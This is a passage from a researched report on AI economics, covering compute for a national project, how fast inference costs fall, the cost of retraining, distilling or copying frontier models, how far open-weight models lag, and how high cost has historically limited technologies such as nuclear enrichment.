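| Use less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast | × 2 | 1.2 × 10^29 operations |

Apollo alone took about half of NASA's share, which would give about 6 × 10^28 operations.

The second route starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho estimated that the United States already had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware, after depreciation, and would add about $230 billion a year if sales followed their trend. That would equal 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. They estimated that a 100-day run on all of these would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations. With the first route's assumptions about speed and precision, the result is closer to 1.9 × 10^29, almost exactly their headline figure.

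A national project that took the second route wouldn't need much new money, because the companies were already on course to buy the chips. The government would put all those chips to work on one model. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and allow training runs of a given size about a year earlier.

Electricity looks like a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho allow. Their estimate of 7.4 gigawatts assumes 40 per cent utilisation and appears to scale the power down to 40 per cent of the maximum. But a chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed still draws most of its maximum power. Cottier and colleagues put average draw at about 75 per cent, which would raise the requirement to nearly 14 gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh's costs also imply a higher figure, since $732 billion over three years at $41 billion per gigawatt pays for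 about 18 gigawatts. The 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, which Berg and Ho thought could supply the whole project, probably wouldn't be enough, although the government might use emergency powers to take electricity from existing plants, or spread the training run over several sites.

They also assume that political support holds and the supply of chips continues. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it would also cut off most of the supply of advanced chips. Developers also have to test each increase in scale with smaller runs, and more money can't easily speed this up. With a year left before the end of 2027, the United States has not pooled its companies' chips, though the four largest hyperscalers are spending more than twice $244 billion a year inside the country.

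## How fast does a given level of AI capability become cheaper to run?

The companies building these data centres sell a product that quickly gets cheaper. By recent estimates, the price of a fixed level of capability, such as a set score on a test, falls by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. The price of the best performance on the market doesn't fall in the same way. In November 2026, Anthropic's top model cost more than twice as much per task as its top model in September.

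### Measuring the fall

To measure how fast the price falls, researchers choose a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and a target score. They find the cheapest model that had reached that score at each date, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of its price over time. A price that falls by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope gives the factor.

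In 2025, Epoch AI tracked how the price of reaching a given score changed on six benchmarks. One of them was GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored 33 per cent in March 2023. The table lists the models that matched or beat that score at a new low price. Prices are per million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.

| Date | Model | Score | Price | Price on the fitted line |
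|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The line is:

*ln(price) = 3.97 − 3.7 × years since March 2023*

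Each year therefore divides the price by e^3.7, or about 40, and the price halves every ten weeks.

Prices are often far from the line. The first and last prices alone give a 27-fold fall per year, and almost all of the decline had happened by May 2024. The price then barely changed for seven months, although the cheapest model at the end of that time was much better than GPT-4. A score of 33 per cent is also a low bar, since guessing among the four possible answers to each question would get 25 per cent.

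Epoch AI found that the price of matching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell slowest, from $3.25 to $0.12 in eighteen months. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. That is a factor of about 60, and the annual figure of 900 assumes the price keeps falling at the same rate for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

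### Price per token and cost per task

The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses, so a lower price per token doesn't always make the task cheaper. In late 2025, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 completed a large set of tests with 48 million tokens, while GPT-5.1 needed 81 million. Opus 4.5 still cost more, at $1,498 compared with $859, because Anthropic charged much more per token. The number of tokens matters most for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

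Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025, and fitted this equation:

*log(cost) = a + b × score + c × time*

The score is on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The number *c* gives the change in cost over time for models with the same score. The main analysis excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

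They found that costs fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90 per cent interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on a mathematics competition test (5.3 to 25.9), which they summarise as 5 to 10 times a year. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was 4.7, but it rests on only 13 data points and its interval includes rising costs.

These figures are lower than most of Epoch AI's, partly because they account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. They also leave out the period before April 2024, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest prices may have fallen unusually fast while the technology was new.

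The estimated rate also depends on the choice of scores. Each of Epoch AI's series starts with the price of a well-known model, often soon after it set a new standard, when few rivals could match it. Gundlach and colleagues combined models at many levels. When they separated the levels, the cost of the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while that of the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7.

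### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated why costs fell. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They therefore treated the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress. If prices across all models fell faster, they took that as a sign of shrinking profit margins. To separate hardware from algorithms, they divided the technical progress by the yearly improvement in hardware and attributed the rest to algorithms.

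| Yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| All causes, multiplied together | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

"Algorithms" here includes a broad range of methods for making models cheaper to run. Developers train small models to imitate the answers of large ones, a technique called distillation. They also design models that use only some of their weights for each token, and write software that serves more users on the same chips.

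The hardware figure may be slightly too high. The paper assumes that costs fall by 30 per cent a year, which is a factor of 1.43, but the research it cites reports that performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the figure for algorithms to about 3.5.

The figure for competition is much less certain because it is the ratio of two estimates that each have a wide interval. It matters for forecasts because, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues pointed out in an earlier analysis, competition stops lowering prices once they are close to the cost of providing the service, whereas technical progress could continue for longer.

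Customers usually have to switch models to benefit from these savings. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a developer changing the token price of an existing proprietary model. The savings are also concentrated among the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, including those that were poor value at release, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the uncertainty interval includes no fall.

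### Has the pace held in 2026?

The pace seems to have held steady. In February, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimated that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In September, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated a factor of 13. That is a little above Gundlach and colleagues' range, but the difference is too small to show that the fall is speeding up.

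The February article also acknowledges that Epoch AI's 2025 study did not account for reasoning models, and that developers could have distorted its results by training their models to do well on familiar tests. It offers a newer example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach that score in December. The newer model's price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five a year.

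List prices have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, a roughly fourfold drop each year. This comparison doesn't hold capability fixed, because the models on sale in 2026 were much better.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index and has reported an average cost per task since June. Its results page *Anthropic* lists Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2025, with a score of 7 at $0.53 a task. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, scored 19 at $0.044 a task on its lowest effort setting. Within about a year, a better model was available at a twelfth of the cost per task. Other companies may have offered a cheaper alternative to Claude 4.5 Haiku in 2025, so prices across the whole market may have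 fallen more slowly.

Some of the apparent fall in cost may come from tests that are too easy. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 at $0.55 a task. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 62 at $3.14 a task, so nearly the same score became almost six times cheaper in three months. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder version of the index. Claude Opus 5 led Muse Spark 1.3 by two points on the old version and leads by seven on the new one, even though Muse Spark 1.3 runs at a higher effort setting on the new version. Harder tests can spread all scores further apart, but the wider gap also fits Epoch AI's warning that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and can be less reliable elsewhere.

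Epoch AI also expects that models below some size will be too small to work as general agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The 2026 figures show no sign that developers have reached that limit.

### Why the best performance can cost more

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-performing model on each of their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They explain that if tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many, the better score costs 10 times as much as the old record did. The exact rates are uncertain because their sample has only five to seven record-setting models for each benchmark.

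This extra spending accounts for some of AI's apparent progress. Holding cost fixed roughly halves the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond. It makes less difference in mathematics, where a model costing $0.10 could match what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier.

Agents use even more tokens because they read files, try things and check the results. Each step adds text, and the model may have to reread much of what came before. Developers store this repeated text in a cache and charge less for it. Anthropic cut its price for cached text by 75 per cent when it released Fable 5.1 in September, but Artificial Analysis found that the average task cost $3.76, or 20 per cent more than with Fable 5. The new model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens.

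The same thing happened in November on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a fifth lower than Fable 5.1's. But on the current index, the cost per task at maximum effort rose from $12.99 for Fable 5.1 to $26.54 for Fable 5.2. If both models used a similar mix of tokens, Fable 5.2 used about two and a half times as many tokens per task.

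Developers can also charge more for each token. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

A better model can cost less to run. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 did long office tasks better than Fable 5 and cost less, at $17.79 per task compared with $22.30. Newer models can also take fewer steps. On another test of office work, Artificial Analysis counted 24 steps per task for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1.

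The next table gives current costs for Anthropic's models and for those listed in Artificial Analysis' *Meta*. The word in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it finishes.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $26.54 | 41.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 62 | $9.08 | 15.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (low) | 54 | $3.10 | 5.5 |
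| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | $0.41 | 14.8 |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 |

One task on Fable 5.2 at maximum effort costs as much as 190 tasks on Muse Ember. Much of that cost goes toward a small improvement, since raising the score from 62 to 65 nearly triples the cost. The extra cost is worthwhile only when the work would be unusable without those last few points.

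The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this will be a lasting burden, because recent training methods help mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every use, whereas training is a one-time cost. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any particular capability soon falls. In its example, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. This assumes a tenfold fall each year, the faster end of Epoch's range. If the cost fell fivefold each year, the task would still cost $2,000 after two years.

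Both can be right, because Ord describes the cost of the newest capabilities, while Epoch AI describes the cost of older ones. A customer who always needs the best model keeps paying the high price. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if this price continues to rise, the best models may be available only to people and organisations with large budgets.

### The two curves side by side

Anthropic's models show both trends on the current version of the index. The table's third column tracks the best score, and the last column tracks the cheapest way to match Opus 5's score of 44.

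| Date | Best Anthropic model | Cost per task of the best | Cost per task of a score of at least 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Opus 5 (max), 44 | $11.82 | $11.82 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 50 | $10.85 | $7.54 (Fable 5.1, high) |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 (max), 65 | $26.54 | $2.45 (Opus 5.5, medium) |

In four months, the cost of matching July's best score fell by a factor of almost five. The cost of getting the best score available more than doubled over the same period, despite a slight dip in September. The table covers one company over a short period, so it can't give a reliable yearly rate.

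A single new model can both raise the highest score and lower the cost of reaching a given score. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 scored higher than Fable 5.1 but cost more. At low effort, it scored 54 for $3.10, beating Fable 5.1's best score at less than a third of the cost.

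## What does it cost to reproduce a frontier model, or to copy one?

Customers benefit from falling prices but depend on the developer to keep selling. An actor that wants its own model has to train one from scratch, train one on a better model's answers, or get a copy of somebody else's weights. Repeating a $100 million training run three years later probably costs $2 million to $7 million. Training on a better model's answers can save more, but mostly for a developer that already has a good model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but running the copy for a million people requires about $400 million of chips and buildings.

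### Training the model again

Retraining gets cheaper as chips improve and as algorithmic progress (cleaner data, better model designs or better training settings) reduces the number of operations needed to reach the same result.

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. It found that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The study also found that this was faster than improvement in other kinds of software, but that growth in compute still contributed more to the decade's progress.

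*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar figures: a 2025 guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about 4 times a year, and an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of about 3. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, not training them, which weakens the agreement.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. MIRI is a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI. The analysis fits a line through only those models that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model.

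Data from Epoch AI show how such rates can arise. Grok 4 took about 5.0 × 10^26 operations to train and scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Less than seven months later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 and took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, 86 times fewer. But Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, scored higher, and took about an eighth of the compute, although Epoch AI labels the compute figures for both models speculative. According to a comment under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, starting from models like Grok is a weakness, but the rates are also high in groups of models that don't include them.

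Training efficiency has improved more slowly for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, a tiny run by today's standards, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a factor of 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

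This is probably partly because many innovations help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a design that uses only some of its weights for each token might save 10 per cent of the compute in a small run but 75 per cent in a run 100,000 times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines a supposed 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Most of the innovations tested help equally at every scale, and together they give less than a tenfold gain, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary from the same research group. Repeating an old run with far less compute therefore loses some of the benefit of the newer methods.

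GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, is the usual example of a cheap reproduction. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that the original training cost about $43,000. In early 2026 he matched its scores for about $73, in three hours on a single server with eight chips, though almost nobody would now pay to use a model at that level. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year, including the gains from better hardware. Patel and Han's rate of 1.9 times a year, multiplied by the 1.3 times a year that Berg and Ho assume for hardware, gives almost the same result.

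### Has algorithmic progress sped up?

The newest evidence is OpenAI's own record of how well its models predict text before the later training on tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published it as a possible basis for shared safety limits. The measure is log-perplexity:

*log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)*

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

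OpenAI's figures don't hold compute fixed, so they can't separate the effect of a bigger run from that of a better method, and they don't show that the compute needed for a given result is falling seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the curve bends because OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare compute. If so, part of the jump is a one-off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test sample is small.

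Prediction is also only part of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's models barely improved by this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 was far more useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in reply and also stresses that loss does not capture this stage.

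Ho and colleagues' factor of 3 is therefore still the most usable figure, despite its age. OpenAI's record does suggest that anyone trying to match the frontier now has to keep up with faster progress than in 2024.

### A $100 million model, three years later

Suppose a developer spent $100 million on a model's final training run, and a newcomer wants to match the result three years later. Hardware gives 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, or 2.2 times over the period. The newcomer's cost is then:

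*$100 million ÷ (2.2 × yearly algorithmic gain³)*

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Where the figure comes from | Cut in compute over three years | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Patel and Han, small models | 6.7 times | $6.8 million |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 27 times | $1.7 million |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 64 times | $0.7 million |
| 16 times | MIRI, low | 4,096 times | $11,000 |
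| 60 times | MIRI, high | 216,000 times | $210 |

MIRI's rates produce absurd results when extended over three years, though they may fairly describe how fast the most efficient developers caught up for a while. A range of $2 million to $7 million seems reasonable.

The newcomer also has to pay for staff and experiments. On the earlier estimates, developing GPT-4 cost between 3.5 and 4.8 times as much as its final training run. At the same ratios, a model three years behind the frontier would cost the newcomer between $6 million and $32 million in total, which many companies and every government could afford.

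### What did DeepSeek's $5.6 million pay for?

The most famous low figure comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its technical report for the V3 model, published in December 2024, gave this breakdown:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training on tasks | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
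| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price for the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The total also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips. GPT-4's older chips cost $30,700 each, including their servers and network. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost $63 million.

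The figure is believable as the price of one run. A common rule estimates training compute at six operations per weight per token. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Dividing that by the chip-hours of the main training implies that each chip ran at about a third of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary. V3 was also efficient, needing about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next-best open model, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

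The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, so the matching figure for GPT-4 is the $40 million for its final run, not another company's whole budget. GPT-4's run cost seven times as much, and OpenAI had finished it more than two years earlier. If DeepSeek's experiments used the typical share of compute that Cottier and colleagues found, V3 cost about $12 million in compute, excluding salaries.

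DeepSeek later published an even lower figure, $294,000, for turning V3 into its reasoning model R1. This figure covers only the extra training, so it is what R1 would cost someone who already has V3.

### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also distil a rival's stronger model by sending it many questions, discarding the bad answers, and training its own model to produce the good ones.

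Training on another model's answers saves mostly on the search for solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a hard problem hundreds of times before it succeeds, and the developer pays for every attempt. A student model that trains on a finished solution skips the failures. The answers are cheap. A million answers averaging 5,000 tokens each would cost $200,000 at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's output.

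But the student model has to be good enough to learn from the answers. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation shrinks the expensive last gap between a strong model and a nearly frontier one, and that Chinese developers also have excellent researchers, substantial compute and strong models of their own. Sequoia is an investment firm with a stake in the outcome, but the argument fits how distillation works. The method is tempting for any developer short of chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

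Distillation also makes algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Microsoft trained Phi 4, which has 14 billion weights, on about 10 trillion tokens, some of them written by GPT-4o. At six operations per weight per token, that took about a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's compute, yet Phi 4 easily beats GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. An estimate that compares the two models attributes the whole saving in compute to better methods, when part of it came from OpenAI's spending on GPT-4o.

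During 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese developers of collecting their models' answers in bulk while hiding who was asking. Both compete with the companies they named, and even if the collection was large-scale, that wouldn't show how much of a model's ability came from it. Sequoia expects enforcement to make the practice slower and more expensive without ending it. A developer that relies on distillation (training on another model's answers) can't get far ahead, because someone else has to build the better model first.

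### Copying the weights

Sending the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. Copying an open-weight model requires only that download, but copying a secret one means stealing the file, and nobody has measured well what that costs.

Running the copy costs more because all the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. Eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips hold about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and some working space. Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $4 million for a rack of 72 is about $56,000 a chip, so a server for one user costs about $450,000. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes cuts this to two chips, or about $110,000, but makes the answers slightly worse. A user can also rent the chips instead of buying them.

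The estimates for larger numbers of users assume that one eight-chip server handles 100 conversations at a time and that 5% of a chatbot's users are active at the busiest moment. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs about $7 million per rack, including the building and power supply.

| Use | Running at once | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 1 | 8 | $0.45 million, server only |
| A million chatbot users | 50,000 | 4,000 | $390 million |
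| A million agents working nonstop | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | $7.8 billion |

The number of conversations per server is the least certain figure because it depends on the model and the length of the text. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions with efficient open models.

A thief could therefore run a stolen model but would struggle to offer it to the public on the original developer's scale. For some purposes, though, a few copies are enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, and limits on chip supply do little to prevent misuse that cheap.

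### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most actors don't need to steal weights, because developers give away models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From January to May 2026, it was four months, or 8 points.

Other tests show longer lags. *How far behind are open models* sets thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. In 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

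The most likely reason for the difference is that some developers of open models train on public questions or very similar material. If so, the private figure is the better guide, though it could be a little too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower the models' scores.

A single release can make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the best closed model was already at 60. Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. In *AI race splits in two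 as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Axios took this as a sign of how quickly the lead can shrink. But when Epoch AI measured cyber skills in October, the best open model was still six to seven months behind, at the low end of Amodei's range.

Epoch AI's latest available estimate, from August 2025, is that models that fit on a single consumer graphics card lag frontier models by a year or less. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 50 billion weights at half a byte each.

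| Date | Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Consumer card: GPQA, MMLU, Artificial Analysis index, LMArena | 12 months or less |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | 4 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
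| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

### What the lag figures miss

A short lag in months can go with a large gap in ability. Although the average lag was only four months, Epoch AI likens the 8-point gap of early 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, only 1.6 points above GPT-5 from the previous August. Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's score in November with a jump to 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6's release, GPT-5.5 Pro was almost 8 points ahead of it.

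The lags also count only gaps that an open model has closed. If closed models pulled far ahead this autumn, the lag would not reflect it until an open model caught up. Each lag is measured from the closed model's release, not from when its developer first had it working. OpenAI's pretraining record includes an internal model that is already well ahead of GPT-6.2, so open models are further behind the best model in existence than any of these lags indicates.

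The lags also depend on companies choosing to publish their models' weights. Meta once led in open weights with its Llama models but sells Muse Spark only as a service, and Alibaba has done the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. If the Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, the measured lag would grow even though their abilities hadn't changed.

For many uses, the distance to the frontier hardly matters. A programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models* pays for Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes works with Qwen 3.6 27B, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, because its weaknesses force the user to keep understanding the code. The distance also hardly matters for harmful uses, because an open model that is good enough for a particular attack remains so as the frontier advances.

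## Has high cost kept technologies in few hands and under control?

High cost has kept some technologies in few hands, but usually only while the cost stayed high, and rarely on its own. Nine states have nuclear weapons today and only one has landed people on the Moon, but cost only partly explains either fact. Advanced chipmaking is the best example of high cost making a technology easier to control, though controls on chips have slowed Chinese AI developers without stopping them. Human genome sequencing is a clear counterexample, since the first genome took a project of about $3 billion and a laboratory can now sequence one for a few hundred dollars.

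### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more money it takes to adopt and the more an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The financial barrier depends mainly on the cost of each unit, and is lower if the technology also has commercial uses. Organisational change is hardest when an innovation alters what a force sees as its main job, or threatens people with high status, such as fighter pilots.

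The table draws on Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book.

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies chose submarines and anti-ship missiles instead |
| Nuclear weapons | High but falling | Low | Few adopters at first, then some poorer ones |
| Dreadnought battleships | High | Lower for navies without an old fleet | Germany gained on Britain after a slow start |
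| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not |

Suicide bombing shows that even a cheap innovation may not spread. Horowitz's explanation is that older groups found it harder to change. Critics in an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange argue that a group's size would be a better measure of its flexibility than its age, which Horowitz uses. The carrier case also suggests that money isn't enough. The Soviet Union could afford a vast nuclear arsenal, but it tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

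Horowitz argues that nuclear weapons have a financial advantage over aircraft carriers because a state can pay for them gradually and even a crude bomb gives it enormous power. A large entry cost is less of a barrier if a country can spread it over twenty years.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. The more computing it takes to create an algorithm, the fewer countries can create one. But a finished algorithm is software, which spreads more easily and needs much less computing to run. If the hardware stayed too expensive for companies in most countries, he expected AI to spread only through trade, agreements between states, or espionage. He expected commercial demand to speed the spread, as it did for railways, whereas stealth aircraft, which have no civilian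 market, have spread slowly.

In his later essay *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz thought it unlikely that a few companies or countries would monopolise knowledge of AI, partly because computing was getting cheaper and partly because knowing that a rival has solved a problem helps others to solve it. Training frontier models has nevertheless become more expensive, so the theory predicts that the newest models will spread slowly and models a few years old will spread quickly.

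Horowitz also limited his conclusions to narrow AI, and thought that a breakthrough in general AI could give a substantial advantage to the first country to achieve it. *Engines of power* argues that AI is closer to electricity, which kept improving and changed many other technologies, and that much military scholarship wrongly treats it as a narrow advance like the aircraft carrier or the atomic bomb.

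### How the bomb got cheaper

The wartime K-25 plant pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, whereas a centrifuge spins the gas in a tube at high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Pipes carry this richer gas to the next centrifuge, and a chain of many machines can reach the enrichment a bomb needs.

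The modern gas centrifuge spread with the people who knew how to build it. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union as a prisoner after the war. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* recounts that American agents intercepted him on his release in 1956 and eventually persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. That work led to new centrifuges in the United States and in the countries behind Urenco, a European enrichment company. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who worked for Urenco in the Netherlands, then helped Pakistan's weapons programme after India's 1974 nuclear test.

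R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the US State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), he compares the Oak Ridge plant with a centrifuge plant. The Oak Ridge plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year, he writes, would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator, and cost as little as $20 million.

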